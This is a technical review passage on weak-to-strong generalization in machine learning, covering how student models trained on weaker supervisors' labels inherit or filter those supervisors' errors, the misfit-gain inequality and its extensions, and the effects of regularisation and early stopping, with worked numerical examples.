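PGR varied widely between these label sets and the real weak model's labels, although all had the same accuracy. Students trained on the real weak model's labels often generalised well at first and then began to learn the model's errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster. With random errors, generalisation often improved throughout training.

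The effect of a pattern in the supervisor's errors depends on whether the student can recognise the examples it covers. For example, a supervisor might label 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 200 of them long, and get 300 wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, it mislabels 60 of the long questions and 240 of the short ones. Most labels are right in both groups, so a student with plenty of such data can learn to answer everything correctly. If the supervisor instead mislabels 180 of the long questions and 120 of the short ones, most labels for long questions are wrong. A student that can use length freely will learn to reverse its answers on long questions, so its accuracy will be 80%.

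A student that can't make its answer depend on length in this way will do better. Consider a linear probe with one feature for the correct answer and another for length. To reverse its answer on long questions, the probe would need the product of the two features, which it can't form from a weighted sum. If "yes" and "no" are equally common in both groups, logistic regression will give no weight to length, and the probe will answer all 1,000 questions correctly. The same errors on long questions are therefore learnable for one student and little more than noise for another.

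Systematic errors of this kind are common in practice. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) gives the example of medical labels that are biased toward certain patient groups or imaging devices. A student that can identify the device from a scan may be able to learn the bias.

### Writing the supervisor's answer into the question

Burns and colleagues suspected that a superhuman model would be very good at imitating people, and that their own students were unrealistically bad at imitating weak models. As an extreme test, they wrote the weak label into the prompt, so that a student could copy its supervisor just by repeating one word. They added "I think this is correct. What do you think?" if the weak model's answer was "correct", and the same text with "incorrect" if it wasn't.

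Average PGR was 0.002 ± 0.003, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. The confidence loss, an added training term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions, gave a PGR of about 0.8 on the original tasks but only 0.046 ± 0.108 with the label in the prompt. It still produced some real generalisation on several tasks, which fits the wide spread of the latter figure.

The pretrained students had the same knowledge as before, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the drop. The drop shows that a student may fail to use its knowledge when a simpler rule fits the labels perfectly. But the added sentence could also have a direct effect, because a language model may tend to agree with an opinion in its prompt regardless of its training labels. Testing the trained students on prompts without the sentence would help separate the two explanations. If they then did well, they would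 have kept the ability to do the task and relied on the sentence only when it was present.

### Similarity of errors in existing models

In these experiments, the researchers designed the errors or the means of copying them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much existing language models differ in their errors, and whether this difference predicts gains from weak supervision.

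Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors because accurate models agree often even when their mistakes are unrelated. Two models that are each 90% accurate and err independently will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. Error consistency, a measure from earlier work on image classifiers, corrects for this:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) is the share expected from independent models with accuracies a₁ and a₂. On yes-or-no tasks, c_obs is simply the agreement. The student of randomly flipped labels in the earlier illustration has an agreement of 66% and an expected agreement of 66%, so k is 0. A student with 70% accuracy and 95% agreement with an equally accurate supervisor has a k of 0.88.

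Goel and colleagues extended this measure to questions with several options and to models that give probabilities. Their version, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or CAPA, uses the same formula for k but replaces c_obs with the average of

Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o)

where the sum runs over the options o of a question, and p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give to each option. This is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Two models that are wrong in different ways therefore no longer count as agreeing. The expected agreement changes to match. It uses the average probability each model gives to the correct option in place of its accuracy, and assumes that independent models spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. On yes-or-no tasks with hard answers, CAPA reduces to error consistency.

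Goel and colleagues paired four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong ones of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. Before any weak training, they measured the CAPA between each supervisor and its student. They then trained the student with the confidence loss, using low-rank adapters, which add a small number of trainable weights to a network. They defined the gain as the student's improvement over its own initial accuracy, so a student can show a gain without overtaking its supervisor. They measured the initial accuracy by training only a classification layer, which is in effect a linear probe.

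The average accuracies over the 180 runs were as follows.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong student before weak training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Strong student after weak training | 82.5% |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3% |
| Questions that the supervisor or the ceiling gets right | 89.2% |

These averages give a PGR of about 46%. Gains were larger on tasks where the supervisor and student made less similar errors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation comes from differences in accuracy. It fell to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation in gain.

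Goel and colleagues found that similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between model pairs, so the 180 runs are closer to 15 independent observations than to 180. With only 15, even the partial correlation of −0.35 would not be statistically significant. They also excluded three weaker supervisors because some were less accurate than the untrained student, whose accuracy then fell during weak training. The result therefore applies to supervisors that start out more accurate than the student.

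### Which errors the trained students copied

Goel and colleagues also sorted the questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling had answered them correctly. On test questions that only the ceiling got right, the trained students were right 71.9% of the time and repeated the supervisor's error about 28% of the time. On such questions from their training set, they were right only about 56% of the time and repeated about 44% of the errors. The students had fitted many of the supervisor's errors without learning a rule that reproduced them on new questions.

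On test questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues conclude that the supervisor passed on knowledge that the ceiling lacked, and that the usual ceiling is therefore too low. The supervisor may well have contributed something, but 42.2% probably overstates how much. Fine-tuning on a different random half of the correct labels changed about 11% of a model's predictions, and such changes are likely to be more common on borderline questions, where one good model is right and another is wrong. The averages in the table also imply that the supervisor was right and the ceiling wrong on only about 3% of test questions, compared with about 10% for the reverse.

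A student can learn to copy its supervisor even if the two have low similarity before training. A probe on all the features of a frozen network may make quite different errors from M_k when trained on correct labels, but it can still copy M_k's errors if it is trained on M_k's labels instead. The correlation Goel and colleagues found may therefore depend on models that, like theirs, are not very good at imitating one another.

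They acknowledge that they have not established causation, which would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable. That is hard with language models but easy with truncated probes. Rotating the features before truncation produces supervisors that make different errors, and the experimenter can select those with equal accuracy. If similarity itself matters, students should gain more from the supervisors whose errors differ most from those of the full probe.

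In a separate analysis of 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after correcting for chance. If low similarity helps weak supervision, this trend would reduce the gains from using one capable model to supervise another.

### Is the ability to copy enough to explain the results?

Burns and colleagues suggest that students generalise better when their supervisor's errors are harder to imitate. This fits their results, but a student can also be badly misled by errors it cannot imitate.

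In a simple example, a probe has a single feature s, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the correct answer is "yes" when s is positive. The labels are +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and 30% of them are wrong. In each case below, the labels are symmetric around zero, so logistic regression puts its boundary there. The weight it gives s has the same sign as the average of s times the label.

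| Which 30% of labels are wrong | Average of s × label | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen ones | 0.32 | 100% |
| Those closest to the boundary | 0.68 | 100% |
| Those farthest from the boundary | −0.13 | 0% |

No boundary on s can reproduce any of these error patterns, yet the student gets every answer wrong when the errors are farthest from the boundary. The mislabelled examples have large values of s, so they outweigh the correct labels even though there are fewer of them. A probe with more features would usually give a less extreme result, but the example shows that it is too crude to ask only whether a student can copy an error pattern exactly. A student that can't express the whole pattern may still learn the part that its features can express.

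Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study linear students that minimise squared error on a shared frozen representation. Such a student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two settings. The student's squared error is 3 when the larger component of their errors lies outside what its features can express, and 6 when it lies inside.

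A supervisor's accuracy does not always predict its value to the student. In a synthetic experiment, Li and Cai ranked supervisors by accuracy and by value to the student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when the errors had structure. Li and Cai leave open how often the two rankings differ for real supervisors.

A student that can copy its supervisor perfectly may still outperform it if it has too few labels to complete the copy. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a supervisor and a student with the same features. Both are trained to convergence by linear regression without a penalty, and the student learns from the supervisor's exact numerical predictions. When the student has fewer labels than features, many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly,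 and training converges to the smallest. These weights keep only the part of the supervisor's weights in the directions covered by the student's training inputs.

Whether a student benefits from copying only part of its supervisor depends on how much useful signal and how much noise the missing part contained. With very few labels, the student loses too much signal. Once it has as many independent examples as features, it reproduces the supervisor, including the noise. In between, there can be a range in which the student has a lower expected error than its supervisor. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a similar pattern in a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, where the gain eventually fell towards zero as more teacher labels were added, even when the student had much greater capacity.

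What a student learns also depends on how its supervisor was trained. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove that in regression with a penalty on large weights, a student can compensate for a supervisor whose penalty was too weak. Such a supervisor has fitted some of the noise in its training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove part of that noise, even if the student's features would let it copy the supervisor exactly.

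Burns and colleagues had their M_k supervisors label 13,000 examples. Repeating the experiment with different numbers of labels, from a few hundred upwards, would show how much the result depends on training set size. With randomly flipped labels, accuracy should generally keep rising as the number of labels grows, but with labels from M_k, it might rise above the supervisor's accuracy at some intermediate number and then fall back towards it.

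## Why can a student beat its supervisor when only its last layer is trained?

A student that trains only its last layer can learn only weighted sums of its fixed features. If part of the supervisor's error lies outside what such sums can express, the student leaves that part out, however long it trains. Charikar and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about regression, where labels are numbers and a model's error is its average squared difference from the truth. Their central quantity is the misfit, the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the weak labels. Under conditions set out below,

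student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

The student's gain over its supervisor is therefore at least as large as the misfit. Calculating the misfit requires no correct labels, so an experimenter can use it as a lower limit on the gain where the conditions hold.

### The geometric proof

Let t(x) be the correct answer for input x, g(x) the supervisor's label and s(x) the trained student's prediction. For two functions p and q, let ⟨p, q⟩ be the average of p(x)q(x) over all inputs, and let ‖p‖² be ⟨p, p⟩. Then ‖p − q‖ measures the distance between p and q, and they are at right angles if ⟨p, q⟩ = 0. The supervisor's error is ‖g − t‖², the student's is ‖s − t‖² and the misfit is ‖s − g‖².

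Let V be the set of functions the student can express. The proof assumes that V contains t and is convex, which means that V contains the line segment between any two of its members.

1. Training on the weak labels picks the member of V closest to g. This is s, the projection of g onto V.
2. Move a small fraction h of the way from s towards t. The new point, s + h(t − s), is still in V, so it can't be closer to g than s is. Its squared distance from g is ‖s − g‖² + 2h⟨t − s, s − g⟩ + h²‖t − s‖². If ⟨t − s, s − g⟩ were negative, a small enough h would bring this below ‖s − g‖², so ⟨t − s, s − g⟩ must be zero or positive.
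3. Write t − g as (t − s) + (s − g) and expand the square: ‖t − g‖² = ‖t − s‖² + ‖s − g‖² + 2⟨t − s, s − g⟩. The last term is not negative, so the supervisor's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit.

In other words, the triangle with corners t, s and g has an angle of at least 90 degrees at s. If the student is a linear probe with no limit on its weights, V also contains the points on the far side of s from t. The second step then applies in both directions, so the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

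Apart from squared error, the theorem has four conditions:

- V is convex. Linear probes meet this condition because the average of two weighted sums is another weighted sum.
- The student can express the truth, so some setting of its last layer gives the correct answer for every input.
- The student has unlimited weak labels.
- Training reaches the lowest possible squared error on those labels, without early stopping or a penalty on large weights.

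If the four conditions hold, the student is no worse than its supervisor. The supervisor can be any function, even a very poor one.

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the inequality for when data is limited and the student can only approximate the true function. If the student's best possible error is ε and it learns from n weak labels, the right-hand side grows by terms proportional to √ε, (C/n)^¼ and (log(1/δ)/n)^¼, where C measures how complex V is and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Halving the two terms that depend on n takes 16 times as many labels, and halving the √ε term requires reducing ε to a quarter of its value.

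### A worked example

Suppose three features a, b and c are orthogonal and each has an average square of 1. The average squared error of any prediction is then the sum of the squared errors in its three weights. Let the true function be 2a + b. The student uses a and b, so it can express this function.

A nested supervisor that has only the feature a learns 2a. Its error is 1 because it lacks b. The student can also express 2a, so it copies the supervisor exactly and does no better, even though it has b.

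A second supervisor has features a and c. The truth doesn't depend on c, but the supervisor learned 2a + 2c from a few noisy labels. Its error is 5, with 1 from the missing b and 4 from the false weight on c. Both of the student's features are at right angles to c, so the closest it can get to the supervisor's labels is 2a. The student's error is therefore 1, and its gain of 4 over the supervisor exactly equals the misfit between them.

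The table adds two more supervisors for the same student.

| Supervisor's function | Supervisor error | Student learns | Misfit | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 1 | 2a | 0 | 1 |
| 2a + 2c | 5 | 2a | 4 | 1 |
| 2a + 2b + c | 2 | 2a + 2b | 1 | 1 |
| 2a + b + 2c | 4 | 2a + b | 4 | 0 |

The first two supervisors produce the same student. This student would have no error if it were trained on correct labels, so its PGR, calculated from squared errors, is 0 with the first supervisor and 0.8 with the second. The PGR is higher with the second only because that supervisor is worse. A large misfit is not useful in itself, although Charikar and colleagues ask how to obtain weak models that have one. Changing 2a + 2c to 2a + 10c would raise the misfit from 4 to 100 without changing the student.

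A student that used c as well as a and b would be more expressive but much less accurate, because it would copy 2a + 2c in full and have an error of 5.

The truncated-feature family is nested, so if the M_k experiment were a regression on the supervisor's exact scores, the supervisor's function would always lie in V. The misfit and the gain would then both be zero, however many extra useful features the student had. The real experiment used hard labels, which the theorem doesn't cover, but a logistic regression with unlimited, varied data would still recover the supervisor's boundary. This fits the very small gains that Burns and colleagues measured. Any lasting gain in a nested family has to come from limited data or from training choices such as a penalty or early stopping.

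Independent random noise with a mean of zero, by contrast, is uncorrelated with every function of the inputs, so with enough data the student filters it out.

### Tests on synthetic, molecular and language data

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on their synthetic tasks. They plotted gain against misfit for 100 tasks in each of three set-ups: with the reference network as the student's representation, with separately pretrained networks, and with noisy copies of the reference network. Gain and misfit were nearly equal in all three, as the right-angle argument predicts for linear probes.

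They then swapped the roles in the last two set-ups, so that the supervisor had the better representation. The plots became mirror images of the originals, and the student now did worse than its supervisor by about as much as the misfit. A large misfit can therefore accompany a large gain or a large loss.

In the molecular experiments, the models predicted physical properties such as solubility. The student was a linear probe on MolBERT, a 12-layer network that represents each molecule as 768 numbers. The supervisors were two-layer transformers with between 8 and 96 numbers per representation, pretrained for 2 epochs instead of MolBERT's 100. Charikar and colleagues proposed using the theorem to choose among the resulting students by picking the one with the smallest value of supervisor error minus misfit. The table shows how this rule worked on three datasets, with errors averaged over three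 splits of the data. The rank correlations, calculated from those averages, compare the rule's ordering of the eight students with their actual ordering.

| Dataset | Smallest value of supervisor error − misfit | Error of the student chosen | Lowest error of any student | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| ESOL | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| FreeSolv | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 | 0.57 |

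The exact theorem says that student error is at most supervisor error minus misfit. The average student error exceeded this limit for all 24 supervisor-dataset pairs, and some of the limits were negative, which a squared error cannot be. Charikar and colleagues take the negative values as a sign that the extra terms in the relaxed theorem are not negligible. The rule still ranked students fairly well, but always choosing the widest supervisor would have done equally well on Lipop and ESOL and slightly better on FreeSolv, with an error of 4.78. The rule also requires the supervisor's true error, and anyone who has the correct labels needed to measure it can usually measure the students' errors directly.

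For language, Charikar and colleagues used essays by English learners, scored from 1 to 5 on six criteria such as grammar and vocabulary, and French reviews of public services, scored from 0 to 4. The students were probes on BERT, with 110 million parameters, and CamemBERT-large, with 335 million. Most of the supervisors were smaller models of the same kinds. As before, gain largely followed misfit, though these results are presented only as plots.

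### When the student cannot express the truth

A probe on real features can rarely express the truth exactly. Li and Cai give an identity that doesn't require it to, for a student that projects labels onto the span of its features (the set of all their weighted sums). Any function p is the sum of p_in, its projection onto the span, and p_out, the remainder, which is at right angles to the span. The supervisor's error, as a function of the input, is e = g − t.

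The student learns g_in = t_in + e_in. Its difference from the truth is e_in − t_out, and these two parts are at right angles, so its error is ‖e_in‖² + ‖t_out‖². The supervisor's error is ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖². Subtracting one from the other gives

gain = ‖e_out‖² − ‖t_out‖²

The first term is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't express, so the student doesn't reproduce it. The second is the error the student would make if it trained on correct labels. The student's error includes this second term and all of e_in.

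If the student in the earlier example has only feature a, and the truth is still 2a + b, the best it can do is 2a, with an error of 1. A supervisor that has learned 2a + b + 0.5c has an error of only 0.25. The student trained on its labels learns 2a, so its error is 0.75 higher than the supervisor's, despite a misfit of 1.25. The identity also explains the mirror-image plots, because when the supervisor makes almost no errors, the gain is close to −‖t_out‖² and the misfit is close to ‖t_out‖².

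The identity also applies to the earlier student with a single feature s, which got every answer wrong when the 30% of inputs farthest from the boundary were mislabelled. With squared error as the loss, that student disagrees strongly with its supervisor, with a misfit of 0.98, but its error is still slightly larger, at 1.23 compared with 1.20. This is because the truth is a step function, which no multiple of s can match. The part of the truth outside the span of s has a squared size of 0.36, slightly more than the 0.33 of supervisor error that the student filters out.

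### Choosing among several supervisors

Li and Cai show that a developer combining labels from several models or people can go badly wrong by giving the most accurate supervisors the most weight. The student inherits only e_in, but a supervisor's accuracy depends on both e_in and e_out. In the table of supervisors above, 2a + b + 2c has four times the error of 2a but produces a perfect student.

With squared error and a fixed linear training method, training a student on a weighted average of several supervisors' labels gives the same weighted average of the students trained on each supervisor's labels alone. The best weights therefore depend on how the students' inherited errors combine. For example, two supervisors' errors may be at right angles to each other both inside and outside the student's span.

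| | Total error | Inherited by the student | Weight that minimises label error | Weight that minimises student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1/11 | 10/11 |
| Supervisor 2 | 1 | 1 | 10/11 | 1/11 |

The weights that make the combined labels most accurate leave the student with an inherited error of 0.83. Reversing the weights reduces this error to 0.09. Li and Cai prove that the ratio between the two errors has no upper limit. Similarly, adding another supervisor may improve either the combined labels or the student without improving the other.

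### What unlabelled data leave undecided

The inherited error depends on the truth, so an experimenter without correct labels can't calculate it. For a projection student, Li and Cai write the gain as

gain = misfit − 2⟨t, g − s⟩

Computing the misfit requires only the supervisor's labels and the student's predictions. The last term depends on whether the part of the labels that the student failed to fit was correct, so computing it also requires some knowledge of the ground truth.

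Li and Cai construct two worlds that cannot be told apart without correct labels. Each input consists of three independent coin tosses u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1, and the student can express only weighted sums of u and z. Supervisor 1 gives the label 2u + z + v, and its student learns 2u + z. Supervisor 2 gives the label −2u + z − v, and its student learns −2u + z. The correct label is u/2 + v in the first world and −u/2 − v in the second.

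| | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Error of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Error of supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Error of its student | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weights on supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |
| Student error with the best weights | 2 | 2 |
| Student error with equal weights | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The inputs, labels and student predictions are the same in both worlds, so an experimenter cannot tell them apart with any amount of unlabelled data. Training on supervisor 1's labels makes the result worse by 1 in the first world and better by 3 in the second. An experimenter who uses the first world's best weights in the second gets a student error of 3. Equal weights are the safest choice, with a shortfall of 0.25, and Li and Cai prove that no method without correct labels can guarantee a lower expected shortfall.

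Comparing the supervisors with each other gives no information about errors they all share, because adding a function to the truth and subtracting the same function from every supervisor's error leaves all the labels unchanged.

A rough upper limit on the error the student would have if trained on correct labels can be enough to tell whether it beats its supervisor. If that error is at most ρ², the gain differs from the misfit by at most 2ρ√misfit, so a misfit above 4ρ² guarantees a gain. In the two-world example, ρ² and the misfit are both 1, so the gain must lie between −1 and 3, and the two worlds have gains at the two ends of this range.

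A modest number of correct labels can be enough to choose the weights. With m supervisors, the choice depends on at most m − 1 unknown numbers, however many features the student has. Li and Cai give a method whose expected shortfall is at most v²(m − 1)/n, where n is the number of correct labels and v² is an upper limit on the average squared label for any input. With four supervisors and 300 correct labels, this bound is 0.01v².

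Knowing how the supervisors learned can also help. If a supervisor is the exact least-squares fit to the truth on known features, its predictions are the truth's projection onto those features, so they determine that part of the truth. This is useful in a frozen-representation testbed, where the experimenter built the supervisors. It isn't always enough, because the students' predictions may also contain components that all the supervisors' features miss. We don't have such an equation for language models or human raters. Li and Cai tested their results only on synthetic data, and the theory assumes squared error and one linear training method, with the same settings for every supervisor.

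### Losses used in classification

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the correct class. Minimising it amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a yes-or-no question,

KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Squared error and KL divergence are both Bregman divergences, which obey a version of the Pythagorean inequality used in the proof. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, use this inequality to show that the student's cross-entropy on the truth is at most the supervisor's cross-entropy minus KL(student‖supervisor). The order of the arguments matters because KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) generally differ. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong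 Generalization* (2025) also extends the proof to KL divergence under the same convexity condition.

The theorem requires the student to minimise KL(student‖supervisor), whereas ordinary training on weak labels minimises KL(supervisor‖student). If the supervisor gives hard labels of 0 or 1, KL(student‖supervisor) is infinite unless the student predicts the same label with complete certainty, so the theorem doesn't cover hard-label experiments such as the one with M_k.

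Another problem is that logistic probes don't form a convex set. A logistic probe passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, and the average of two such curves is generally not another one. If one curve rises at −5 and the other at 5, their average has a plateau between them that no single logistic curve can reproduce.

If V is not convex, a student can do worse than its supervisor even if it can express the truth. Suppose the truth is 0 for every input, the supervisor's function is 2a, and the student can express only 0 and 3a. The student picks 3a because it is closer to the supervisor's labels. The misfit is 1, but the student's error is 9 and the supervisor's is 4. If V contained everything between 0 and 3a, the student would have copied its supervisor. Such failures may be uncommon in practice. When Charikar and colleagues made V non-convex in a synthetic experiment by adding a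 tanh, ReLU or sigmoid function after the last layer, gain still followed misfit.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju deal with non-convexity by training k logistic probes on the same frozen features and taking a weighted average of their probabilities. The inequality then holds with an extra error proportional to √(c/k), where c is the number of classes. They used 100 probes in most experiments, so this error should be much smaller for two classes than for the 1,000 in ImageNet.

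On four yes-or-no language datasets, including SciQ, Mulgund and Pabbaraju used GPT-2 to supervise GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL. Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor, and larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. Contrary to the inequality, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. They attribute much of this to students that can't express the truth, since even students trained on correct labels had substantial test losses. When they used the best strong model's predictions in place of the truth, gain and misfit matched more closely. The theorem concerns loss, which can fall without accuracy rising, but accuracy usually rose in these experiments too.

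In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) remove both the convexity condition and the condition that the student can express the truth. They average over all the supervisor-student pairs that random training data and other chance factors could produce, rather than following a single pair. Their inequality has the same form as before, plus a remainder. For squared error, the remainder is twice the student's typical distance from the truth multiplied by its typical distance from the average of all the supervisors that could have led to that student. If the student matches this average, the remainder is zero and the student gains at least the expected misfit. They prove that in one example of penalised regression, the remainder shrinks to zero as the student grows, while the misfit does not.

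The remainder matters a great deal when there is only one supervisor. The average supervisor is then that supervisor itself, and for squared error the inequality becomes

(√(student error) − √misfit)² ≤ supervisor error

This is the triangle inequality, which holds for any three functions, so it can't by itself show that the student beats its supervisor. Unless convexity holds and the student can express the true function, some other fact about training has to keep the remainder small.

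Xu and colleagues also prove an inequality in which the misfit is KL(supervisor‖student), the quantity that ordinary training minimises. The two models' errors are KL(student‖truth) and KL(supervisor‖truth), the reverse of the usual order. These errors are infinite if the correct answer is a definite yes or no and the model is less than certain, so the inequality is useful only for questions whose correct answer is itself a probability.

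## What do limited data, regularisation and early stopping change?

If a student can express its supervisor's function exactly, then with unlimited weak labels, no penalty on large weights and training to convergence, it copies that function and is no more accurate than its supervisor. In practice, students learn from limited labels, usually with a weight penalty or early stopping. Any of these can leave the copy incomplete, and an incomplete copy can be more accurate than the supervisor, even if both use the same features.

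### Why an incomplete copy can be better

A regression with one feature is enough to show this. Scale the feature so that its average square is 1, and let its correct weight be b. The supervisor learned from noisy labels, so its weight is b + e, where e has a mean of zero and a variance of V. The supervisor's average squared error is V. If the student keeps a fraction s of the supervisor's weight, its own average squared error is

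(1 − s)²b² + s²V

The first term is the lost signal and the second is the remaining noise. The student does better than the supervisor whenever (1 + s)V is larger than (1 − s)b², so a small enough cut helps if there is any noise.

If b = 2 and V = 1, the best fraction to keep is 0.8, which reduces the error from 1 to 0.8. A student that keeps 0.6 has the same error as its supervisor, and one that keeps 0.5 has an error of 1.25. If the truth doesn't depend on the feature, b is 0 and the student should drop the feature.

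With many features, the student should drop the weights that are mostly noise and keep the others, but it has no correct labels to tell them apart. Regularisation and early stopping shrink the weights most on the principal components of the features that vary least. With unlimited weak labels and a penalty of strength λ, a student keeps v/(v + λ) of the supervisor's weight on a component with variance v. A student that starts with all its weights at zero and trains by gradient descent in very small steps has learned 1 − e^(−vt) of that weight after time t.

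| Variance of the component | Share kept with λ = 0.1 | Share learned by t = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 10% |

Both methods almost remove the component that varies least. This helps if the truth depends mainly on high-variance components and the supervisor's errors are in low-variance ones, but hurts if the truth depends on a low-variance component.

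### Correcting the supervisor's penalty

If the supervisor also used a penalty, it has already shrunk its weights. In the example with b = 2, the error is lowest when 0.8 of the noisy weight remains. The student can improve on a supervisor that kept 0.9 by shrinking the weight a little more, but if the supervisor kept only 0.7, any further shrinking increases the error.

Moniri and Hassani prove a version of this for regression with many features. The student and supervisor share all d features, which have equal variance, and the true weights are random with a total squared size of about 1. If the supervisor learns from n correct labels with noise of variance σ², its best penalty is

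λ* = σ²d/n

If the supervisor's penalty is at least λ*, penalising the student never gives a gain. If the supervisor's penalty is below λ* and the student has more weak labels than features, any small enough student penalty gives a gain. A student with fewer weak labels than features loses part of the supervisor's weights even without a penalty, so only a middle range of student penalties can help, and only if the supervisor's penalty was far enough below λ*.

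For example, suppose there are twice as many correct labels as features and σ² is 1, so λ* is 0.5. Moniri and Hassani's formulas then give the following errors, excluding the noise in the test labels.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Supervisor with no penalty | 1.00 |
| Its best student, with unlimited weak labels | 0.50 |
| Supervisor with the best penalty | 0.41 |

The student halves its supervisor's error. The ceiling has zero error, so the student's PGR is 0.5, about what GPT-4 typically reached under a GPT-2-level supervisor. But choosing a better penalty for the supervisor would have reduced the error further, without a student. A respectable PGR can therefore come entirely from a badly tuned supervisor.

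The result changes if the student's penalty differs between directions. Moniri and Hassani show that a student whose penalty suits the task better can beat even an optimally tuned supervisor. Penalising some directions less is equivalent to scaling up the features along them before applying a uniform penalty. A pretrained network whose useful features have more variance could therefore provide this advantage.

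### Stopping before the student copies the errors

A wide random-feature student eventually reproduces its supervisor's function, but it learns some parts of that function much sooner than others. Medvedev and colleagues use this to show how early stopping can produce large gains when the supervisor is weak only because it has too few random features.

The mechanism is easiest to see in their linear model. Suppose the truth depends on one input direction with variance 1, and 32,768 other directions each have variance 1/1,024. The supervisor has 1,024 random mixtures of these inputs. No weighted sum of the mixtures isolates the useful direction, so the best one also puts a little weight on many useless directions. The student has far more mixtures and can treat the directions separately. After training for a time of ln 1,024, or about 6.9, it has learned 99.9% of the supervisor's weight on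 the useful direction but only 0.7% of the weight on each useless one.

In this model, if the supervisor's error is L, the student's error is of order L², ignoring logarithmic factors. Errors are scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. In simulations, the best fit for the student's error was 1.12 × L^2.03, so if the supervisor's error were 0.05, the student's would be about 0.0026.

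For networks with the nonlinear features max(0, u·x) and targets that are even polynomials, Medvedev and colleagues prove that the ratio of student error to supervisor error goes to zero as the supervisor gets wider. Their more precise rate for student error, L^1.49, where L is the supervisor's error, assumes that the features affect the error as Gaussian ones would. The simulated students did better, with a fitted exponent of 1.85, but the simulations stopped training at the point of lowest true error, which an experimenter can find only with correct labels.

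*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a related analysis for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. In this setting, the student also filters out noise from the supervisor's optimisation.

### The best possible improvement

Medvedev and colleagues also prove that no student of this kind can do better than order L². Let t be the truth, g the supervisor's function and s the student's, with t scaled so that ‖t‖² = 1. The proof uses the fact that, because the student starts from zero, scaling its predictions down at any stage of training would move them further from the weak labels. This gives ⟨s, g⟩ ≥ ‖s‖², so s lies on or inside the sphere whose diameter is the line from 0 to g.

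The rest is a distance calculation. The supervisor minimises squared error on its features, so g is the projection of t onto their span and ‖g‖² = 1 − L. The sphere has its centre at g/2 and a radius of ½√(1 − L). The truth lies outside it, at a distance of ½√(1 + 3L) from the centre. The student can't get closer to the truth than the difference between these two lengths, so

student error ≥ ¼(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² ≥ ¾L²

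| Supervisor error | Lowest possible student error | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.009 | 91% |
| 0.50 | 0.19 | 62% |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 28% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 10% |

A student can remove almost all the error of a good supervisor but very little of the error of a very poor one. This limit holds for any frozen features, however well the pretrained network suits the task, and with either early stopping or penalties that pull the weights towards zero. It also applies to a chain of students, each trained on the labels of the one before, although the proven limit for a chain is slightly lower, at no less than ¼L².

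The exception is a student whose output layer was pretrained for a similar task, or whose penalty pulls the weights towards such a layer. If that layer is good enough, the student can be more accurate than its supervisor before it is trained on any weak labels. This is a reason to start a testbed's probes from zero, because otherwise a gain may come from that pretraining.

### Targets that are learned at different speeds

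*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) closes most of the gap between L^1.49 and L² for the nonlinear networks. It uses the same set-up, including an infinitely wide student, and divides targets by degree. Degree 1 contains the linear functions of the input, and higher degrees contain patterns that vary more rapidly as the input changes. With d input dimensions, a student needs a training time of order d^(k+1) to learn a pattern of degree k. A supervisor with d^α units can learn the degrees below α.

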